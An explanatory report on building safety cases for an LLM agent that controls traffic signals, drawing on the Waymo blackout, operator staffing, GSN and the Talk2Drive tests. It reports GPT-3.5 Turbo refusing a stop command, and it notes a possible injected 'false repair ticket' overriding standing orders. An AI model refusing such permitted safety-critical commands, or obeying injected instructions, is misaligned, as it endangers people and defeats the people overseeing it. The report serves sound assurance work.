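|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars have no notable problems for several hours |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
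| 20:24 | The chief executive tells the mayor that the reported locations are clear |

At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and gives no separate figure for cars waiting for confirmation. Its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

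SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing. That appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

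There is no evidence that a language model caused any of this. Waymo's driving system has a vision-language component, but the company's blog post, its filing and the city's summary don't mention it. The documented bottleneck was the supply of human answers. Safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the two are hard to separate, because the software's rule to stop and ask created the demand for answers.

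Cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers treat each car as a separate case.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo has added an alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark signals. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. At the hearing, the company reported more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has per car.

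In May 2026 the commission's staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion to more of California. Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, explains that the review covered only Waymo's passenger safety plan. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, but the staff ruled this outside their review because another state agency oversees safe driving. The approval therefore does not establish that the cars would cope with another power cut.

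Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo suspended its San Francisco service before a series of storms in November 2026, after its cars had added to traffic jams during flooding the week before. People can intervene in this way when a weather forecast gives them hours to act, but they would have no such warning of an earthquake.

### A quick answer can be wrong

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These are the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

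In this incident, the car had stopped correctly and the human check introduced the error. Companies say their cars can reject bad advice, but a car that requests help because it is unsure has little basis for rejecting the answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances. It also finds that no federal standards govern remote assistance.

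### How many operators a fleet needs

The average number of busy operators is the rate of requests multiplied by the time each one takes:

operators busy = requests per hour × hours per request

If the traffic agent asks for approval every ten seconds and each approval takes 17 seconds, the city needs 17 ÷ 10 = 1.7 operators who do nothing else. One person would fall further behind every minute or start approving requests without reading them.

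Suppose a robotaxi company in the invented city has 600 cars. Each car asks for help once an hour, and an operator takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, 600 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 5 operators are busy, so having eight on duty seems to leave a comfortable reserve.

Suppose a power failure then causes 200 cars to reach dark traffic signals and request help at nearly the same moment. Eight operators can answer 16 requests a minute, but ordinary requests already take up 10 of those. At the remaining six a minute, clearing the 200 requests would take about 33 minutes, and cars that get past one dark signal may need help again at the next. Answering all 200 within a minute would take 100 operators in addition to the five already handling ordinary requests.

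Reducing the number of requests is much cheaper than adding operators. If the cars received notice of the power cut and only one in ten still had to send a request, the same eight operators would clear the 20 extra requests in just over three minutes. Waymo's blackout marking works this way. One risk is that a car that no longer sends a request may go ahead when an operator would have told it to wait.

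Outsiders cannot do this calculation for a real fleet because all seven companies refused to tell the Senate office how often their cars request help. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which could be more than enough or far too few depending on how often the cars request help. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

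### Control or blame

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that LLM agents should work with people instead of replacing them. A person can correct a hallucination and clarify a vague request. It also argues that a human supervisor makes accountability simpler, because the supervisor can often be "designated the responsible party".

Critics see that last advantage as a danger. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish describes how the nearest person can take the blame for a system they had little control over. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators faulted both the driver's inattention and the company's poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

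In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argues that the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable.

Both sides are partly right, because supervision varies greatly between tasks. An operator has real control over the route when given 20 seconds, a live picture of the bridge and a working "reject" button. Five seconds to spot a short pedestrian phase is not enough for real control, and naming the operator as responsible in that case would protect the city or its supplier more than the pedestrians.

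### Evidence that would count

A safety case needs an estimate of how often the supervisor stops a dangerous action in time when the agent proposes one. Suppose the city wants to claim that its operators stop at least nine in ten. It could slip 30 dangerous requests into ordinary work in a realistic simulator. By the rule of three, the operators would have to stop all 30 to support the claim with 95% confidence. The city should spread the trials over many operators and shifts, since 30 successes by one alert person in the morning would be weak evidence of how a tired colleague performs at night.

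The requests should include mistakes that the agent has made, with the explanations it wrote for them. The mistakes need to be rare, because operators who expect an error every few minutes will look harder than they would in normal work. The city should also count the correct requests that operators block, since blocking one could delay an ambulance. Zou and colleagues warn that researchers often use LLMs to simulate the human participants, which fails to capture how much people vary, and that evaluations often ignore the burden on the people involved.

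A separate exercise should reproduce a city-wide emergency, with every vehicle and agency asking for help at once and some communications down. It should be judged by the slowest response to an urgent request, because a 53-minute wait might not show up in an average. After the power cut, Koopman told Reuters that regulators should require some proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Operators would also have to run the junctions regularly without the agent, to show that they still can.

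If the operators passed the trials, and one in 1,000 of the agent's requests was dangerous, the city could claim that at most one request in 10,000 would be dangerous and get past the operators. That claim would cover only hazards that leave the operators enough time. The city would also have to repeat the trials whenever a new model writes more persuasive explanations.

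## Building the safety case and keeping it valid

The operator trials and the tests of the agent, the cabinet and the gate all produce evidence. A safety case sets out why that evidence is enough to let the agent change traffic signals. It also records the assumptions behind this reasoning, because some of them will stop being true.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the safety case to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, railways and high-rise housing adopted it after their own disasters. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company argues that it has met it. This suits LLMs better than a list of prescribed development methods, because so few of those methods work on LLMs.

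The method also leaves the company a lot of freedom. Koopman and Widen point out that under UL 4600, whoever writes the case decides what "safe" means. Habli and colleagues concede that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer, and that industries have adopted them mainly because they look sensible. They add that a case can turn into a paper exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod highlighted.

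### Claims, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot shorten a pedestrian phase below nine seconds". Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record that bears on a claim. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. An assumption is something the case relies on without proving it, and a defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine the case if correct.

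Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws these as a tree. The table shows a short case for the invented city's agent.

| GSN element | Shape | In the city's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Rectangle | Using the agent on Harbour Road is acceptably safe |
| Context | Rounded box | One named model version, typed ambulance dispatches, listed junctions |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard in turn |
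| Goal 2 | Rectangle | The agent cannot cause conflicting greens or a pedestrian phase under nine seconds |
| Goal 3 | Rectangle | The agent does not make ambulances later |
| Goal 4 | Rectangle | Traffic does not stay blocked after an ambulance has passed |
| Solutions | Circles | Cabinet tests for goal 2; 3,000 replayed dispatches for goal 3; tests of a three-minute timer for goal 4 |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The roads department records closures within five minutes |

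In GSN, a "solution" is a pointer to evidence. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished. A small black square, called an assurance claim point, links part of the tree to a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust that part. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping confidence arguments separate from the main safety argument in cases for automated vehicles. In the city's case, the claim that the cabinet rejects short phases belongs in the main tree, and the claim that the people who tested the cabinet did not also design it belongs in the confidence argument.

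A tidy tree of claims can still have gaps in its logic. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue that each step should be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the one above must be true too. Goals 2 to 4 guarantee goal 1 only if the hazard analysis found every important hazard. Writing that down as a separate claim lets reviewers challenge it.

Defeaters make such attacks routine. Someone on the city's team might object that the three-minute timer, which supports goal 4, undermines goal 3 because it can end a green light while an ambulance is still stuck in traffic. The team could let the ambulance's transmitter extend the timer, but would then need evidence that the transmitter works. Bloomfield and Rushby say that before a case is finished, the team must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They regard complacency and confirmation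 bias as the main hazards in assurance, and they keep refuted defeaters in the file so that later reviewers can see them.

They also ask how much a piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. One simple measure of this is

P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose the claim is that the agent misreads one dispatch in 1,000, and the alternative is that it misreads one in 100. The probability of 100 dispatches without a mistake is about 0.90 under the claim and 0.37 under the alternative. The ratio is about 2.5, so such a run is weak evidence for the claim. For 1,000 dispatches without a mistake, the ratio is about 8,500.

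Even then, the test has only measured how the agent handled those 1,000 messages. The safety case must include a claim about how it will handle next year's messages, so it also needs an argument that those will be similar to the ones tested.

### What the main methods contribute

The University of York has published two of the best-known methods for building a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single machine-learning component. It has six stages (scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment), each of which produces part of the safety argument.

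Habli and colleagues describe its use on a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis. The first trained version made sudden large dose changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors. The developers changed the inputs and added a training penalty for sudden dose changes, which cut the figure to 8%. With a rented LLM, the supplier carries out the data and learning stages.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system and its surroundings. SACE sits above AMLAS and has eight stages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. The SACE argument has one branch for operation inside the defined conditions and another for operation outside them. In the invented city, the second branch would have to cover what happens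 when a parade turns onto Harbour Road during an ambulance run.

The BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") connects these technical cases to an ethical one. It covers who benefits from the system and who bears the risk, and it rules out arrangements in which one group gets only risk. It also has a separate module for general-purpose models, in which the developer argues, for each dangerous capability, either that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome with it or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues note that such arguments are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny.

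*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the requirement that engineers understand how critical components work internally. An LLM can't meet this requirement, so the critical claims have to depend on other components. The city could use SACE for the overall structure of its safety case and still follow this advice on where to put the LLM.

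### The Talk2Drive safety argument

Feakins and colleagues tried to write part of a safety case for Talk2Drive, software that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle actions. They chose the hazard of delayed steering and proposed two possible causes, latency and value misalignment. Then they ran the software to see whether the evidence would support the argument.

The 30 commands covered a motorway, a junction and a car park, with ten for each. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribed them, and the software kept no memory of earlier runs.

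| Model | Mean response | Longest response | Distance at 50 km/h in the mean time | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 4.62 s | 25 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 s | 4.55 s | 43 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 5.24 s | 51 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (LLM stage only) | 105.07 s | 243 m | 19 of 30 |

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second, so in GPT-5.2's mean time of 3.09 seconds it travels

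13.9 × 3.09 ≈ 43 metres

The car covers those 43 metres before it begins to respond. A driver who reacts in one second would have covered about 14.

A faster LLM would solve only part of the problem, because transcription alone took 1.19 to 1.63 seconds on average, most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's total time. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering are unsuitable for this job, and they abandoned a test of Gemini 3 Pro Preview because the model was too slow.

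They leave the latency branch incomplete. To finish it, a developer would need a deadline for each command and evidence that the system always meets it. A timer could cancel any steering command that arrives late, so the car would take no action instead of a dangerous one. That may be acceptable for a lane change, but not when a driver says "stop". The obvious solution there is a brake pedal or a stop button that does not go through the LLM.

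### Value alignment and the refusal to stop

ISO/PAS 8800, the standard on AI in road vehicles, defines value alignment as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". According to Feakins and colleagues, it gives the subject only a few short sections. It suggests five measures:

- adversarial testing, which looks for harmful behaviour on purpose
- an ethical framework for deciding what is acceptable
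- value specification, which for an LLM usually means written instructions in the prompt
- reward modelling, which trains the model on judgements of its answers
- robustness testing on a well-defined task

A carmaker that rents a model can test it and write the prompt, but the supplier mostly controls reward modelling, which takes a great deal of computing. Bloomfield and Rushby compare safeguards that adjust the model itself, as a prompt does, to a fox guarding the henhouse.

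GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal to stop is an example of misalignment. Developers train models to refuse requests that might cause harm, but here the refusal itself could cause harm because the car keeps going when it should stop. Nobody knows why the model refused this request.

The alignment branch relies on choosing a suitable model, evaluating it and adding guardrails. Feakins and colleagues mark it as incomplete because the models kept choosing wrong actions and because it is unclear how a safety monitor would work. This gap looks harder to close than the one on latency, which a simple timer can check, because an alignment monitor would have to infer what the driver meant, the same task the carmaker gave the LLM.

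Their evidence also doesn't quite fit their tree. The hazard at the top of the tree is delayed steering, but the refusal concerned stopping. A full case would need a separate branch for a stop command that has no effect. "Value alignment" is a broad label for the other errors. When GPT-5.2 slowed down but ignored the request to change lanes, it may have handled a double instruction badly. Better tests or a simpler command set might fix that without discussing values.

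The agreement scores are weak evidence for or against the models. They measure agreement with the software's default keyword rule, which, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, is not a record of correct answers. All four models scored a match for changing lanes in response to "Please speed up" because the rule did the same. When the driver said "The front vehicle is weird", GPT-5.2 adjusted the car's speed instead of moving to the right. This may well have been safer, but it counted as a mismatch. In Gemini's run, Whisper transcribed "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as just "you". Gemini still answered "stop" and got credit, although its input could not justify that answer.

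The sample of 30 commands is also too small to rank the models. The 95% confidence intervals for their scores overlap, running from about 52% to 83% for GPT-5.2 and from about 39% to 73% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A single refusal still shows that the failure can happen. The makers have since released newer models, and a carmaker that uses one cannot assume that the refusal persists or that it has gone.

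### What the supplier's evidence can support

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) contrasts two traditions. Developers of general-purpose models work upstream, where they try to shape a model's behaviour to fit human values, while engineers building a particular product work downstream and protect it with redundancy, diversity and a few very dependable components. The safety case for a traffic system that uses a rented LLM needs evidence from both.

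The upstream evidence usually comes in a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known weaknesses. It can support claims about which tests the developer ran, on which version, and with what results. The tests often concern dangers to society at large. For example, the British and American AI safety institutes' 2024 evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Such tests don't show whether a model can distinguish between hospitals with similar names, such as the General and the Children's General.

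A system card is often more useful to the city as a source of doubts. Evaluators found that certain prompts could get past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. A similar finding about the city's model would justify a defeater such as "a false repair ticket may override the standing orders". A good result would not remove that defeater, because the supplier tested different attacks on a model without the city's prompt and tools.

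The missing evidence is only partly the supplier's fault, because hazards lie in the environment and the supplier doesn't know what the environment will be. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with aviation, where the US authority certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

The city therefore has to do its own hazard analysis and test the complete agent with local street names, its dispatchers' phrasing, and the city's own tools and network. It also has to check whether the agent refuses to process some messages, such as one about a stabbing. If the city fine-tunes the model on old dispatches, it has to repeat the supplier's safety tests. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data had unintended effects.

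Some questions remain out of reach without the supplier's help. To answer them, the supplier would have to grant

- a fixed version, with notice before any change to the model or the software that runs it
- the individual test results behind the averages in the system card
- enough information about the training data to show whether it contained the city's test messages
- reports of failures that other customers have found

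Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, ask developers to provide programming interfaces that let the organisations carrying the risk obtain such material and connect their own checks. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds its case on those of its suppliers. For example, an LLM supplier might claim that a named version returns a valid tool call within three seconds for 99.9% of requests of a stated length. The city could use that claim directly if its requests met the conditions.

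A supplier may refuse to share test details because they can help attackers and competitors, or to make a specific promise because it can lead to a lawsuit. Published weights would give the city a fixed version of the model but none of the other material.

### A model update

Suppose the supplier announces a new version of the city's model. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US Department of Defense systems, treats maintaining assurance as a separate phase, after preparing for it and establishing it. Only some of the city's existing evidence would still apply to the new version.

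| Evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| Tests of the cabinet's limits and timer | Still valid if the agent has no new way to reach the cabinet |
| Hazard analysis | Needs a review if the new version can do new things, such as read images |
| Supplier's system card | Describes the old version only |
| Response times | Expired, but quick to measure again |
| 3,000 replayed dispatches | Expired |
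| Trials with operators | Expired if the new version explains itself differently |
| Months of service without a late ambulance | No longer direct evidence, though it still supports the surrounding equipment |

The city can begin with regression tests, which rerun the stored dispatches on the new version. Comparing only total errors could miss an increase in dangerous ones. Suppose the old version made 12 minor errors on the 3,000 dispatches, such as holding a green light slightly too long, and none that would have delayed an ambulance. The new version makes only eight errors, but two of them clear the route to the wrong hospital. Although the total has fallen, the 95% upper limit on the rate of dangerous errors has risen from one in 1,000 to about two in 1,000.

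The engineers may then reword the standing orders until both dispatches pass. But this fits the agent to the stored messages, so they are no longer a fair sample and the engineers need new ones. At one dispatch an hour, collecting 3,000 takes 125 days.

A staged release lets the city gather new evidence with little risk. The new version first runs alongside the old one without controlling the signals. It then gives advice, later controls a few junctions, and finally takes over the whole road. At each stage the city needs a written condition for moving on and a quick way to go back. The early stages can provide evidence about how the agent reads messages, but not about how traffic responds, because the signals don't yet follow its commands.

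The city cannot go back to the old version if the supplier has switched it off. Suppose the city gets 60 days' notice, and the new version handles 1,440 fresh dispatches in that time. Even if it made no dangerous error, the rule of three would support a dangerous error rate limit of only one in 480, about twice the rate claimed in the case. The city would have to run the junctions without the agent, or let it only give advice, for about another two months. The case therefore needs a claim that ambulances can manage without the agent for that long, with evidence from a real exercise.

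A supplier can also change a hosted model without announcing it, for instance by adjusting a safety filter in front of it. The city could send the same few hundred test dispatches every night and investigate any clear shift in the answers or response times. This would reveal that the model had started refusing messages about stabbings only if the test set included such a message.

### How monitoring exposes a false assumption

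A safety case can also go out of date even if nobody changes the software. Koopman and Widen collect incidents in which robotaxis met situations their developers had apparently not planned for. One car following an articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. Another hit a pedestrian whom a different car had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of her, and then dragged her while pulling over, a standard fallback that in this case caused further injury. A concert also overloaded the mobile network and stranded cars on a street unrelated to the event.

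Under UL 4600, developers should monitor their safety cases with safety performance indicators. Each indicator measures whether a particular claim or assumption still holds, and has a threshold that triggers action. An ordinary performance figure, such as average ambulance journey time, may be good even when an assumption in the safety case is false.

The city's safety case assumes that the roads department records closures within five minutes. An indicator could compare each recorded time with the time when a detector on that street stopped counting cars. If one closure in ten is recorded half an hour late, the assumption is false, even if no ambulance has yet reached a closed road.

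Indicators can also test an assumed failure rate. Suppose the case assumes that at most one timing request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the agent makes 5,000 requests a month. The gate should then block about five a month. If it blocks 14, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a true rate of one in 1,000 would produce 14 or more in fewer than one month in 1,000. The gate has prevented any harm, but the city now knows that safety depends on the gate more than the case allows for.

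The gate counts only the dangers it recognises. To track misread destinations, the city could count how often dispatchers correct the agent. That number also falls when dispatchers stop checking, so the city should investigate any sudden drop.

### Exclude, contain or accept

People disagree about whether an LLM should have any part in safety decisions. Nine agencies that advise on operational technology would exclude it. Bloomfield and Rushby, and Bensalem and colleagues, would let it take part within limits that other components enforce. A third approach is to accept a system because its safety record is good enough. Koopman and Widen report that Waymo and the robotaxi company Cruise promoted as their main criterion "positive risk balance", which means causing less harm than human drivers do. Neither company proposed this criterion for an LLM by itself, and Waymo also has a separate layer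 that verifies each trajectory.

Excluding the agent from control makes the city's safety case short. If the agent can't send commands, it can't shorten a pedestrian phase or block a street, so goals 2 and 4 hold without further evidence and a model update hardly matters. But patients already arrive late under ordinary signal timings, and excluding the agent does nothing for them. The boundary between advice and control is also unclear, because if a tired operator accepts all of the agent's advice, the model is making the decisions again.

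Containment works well for goals 2 and 4, which depend on the cabinet and the timer, but it is weaker for goal 3. The gate can check that the request matches a signed dispatch and that the route is open, but it can't easily predict that a long green on Harbour Road will hold up a second ambulance on Mill Street. A rule against that would need a traffic forecast, and forecasting traffic was much of the agent's purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the general problem that where the LLM supplies most of a system's function, checking it will probably involve more AI. They think such a system can't be dependable without external checks, but that doesn't mean suitable checks always exist.

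Acceptance on performance relies on what *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes as a comparative argument. This type of argument suits goal 3 well because late ambulances are common enough to count. Suppose 2% of runs are seriously late under ordinary timings and the agent cuts that to 1%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the effect, the city would need about 2,300 runs with the agent and 2,300 without. At one run an hour, collecting them all would take a little over six months.

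The same trial would provide almost no evidence about goal 2. If Harbour Road has one pedestrian death in ten years, we would expect six months without one whether or not the agent was dangerous. Bensalem and colleagues object more generally that an agent's possible failures are open-ended, so no set of tests can cover them all. The supplier may also replace the model just as the trial ends.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. In the invented city, ambulances could arrive sooner on average while children arrive later, because the agent confuses the two hospitals. The public may also not be satisfied with a system that is only better than before. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that people are 100 times less tolerant of a death caused by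 an autonomous vehicle than of one caused by a human driver.

The city can take different positions on different parts of the case. It could deny the agent the maintenance command, leave pedestrian phases and blocked streets to the cabinet and the timer, and use a trial to judge the effect on ambulances, with transmitters in the vehicles as a backup. If the trial shows no improvement, there is no benefit to justify the agent's remaining risk, and the city should follow the agencies' advice and take it off the signals.
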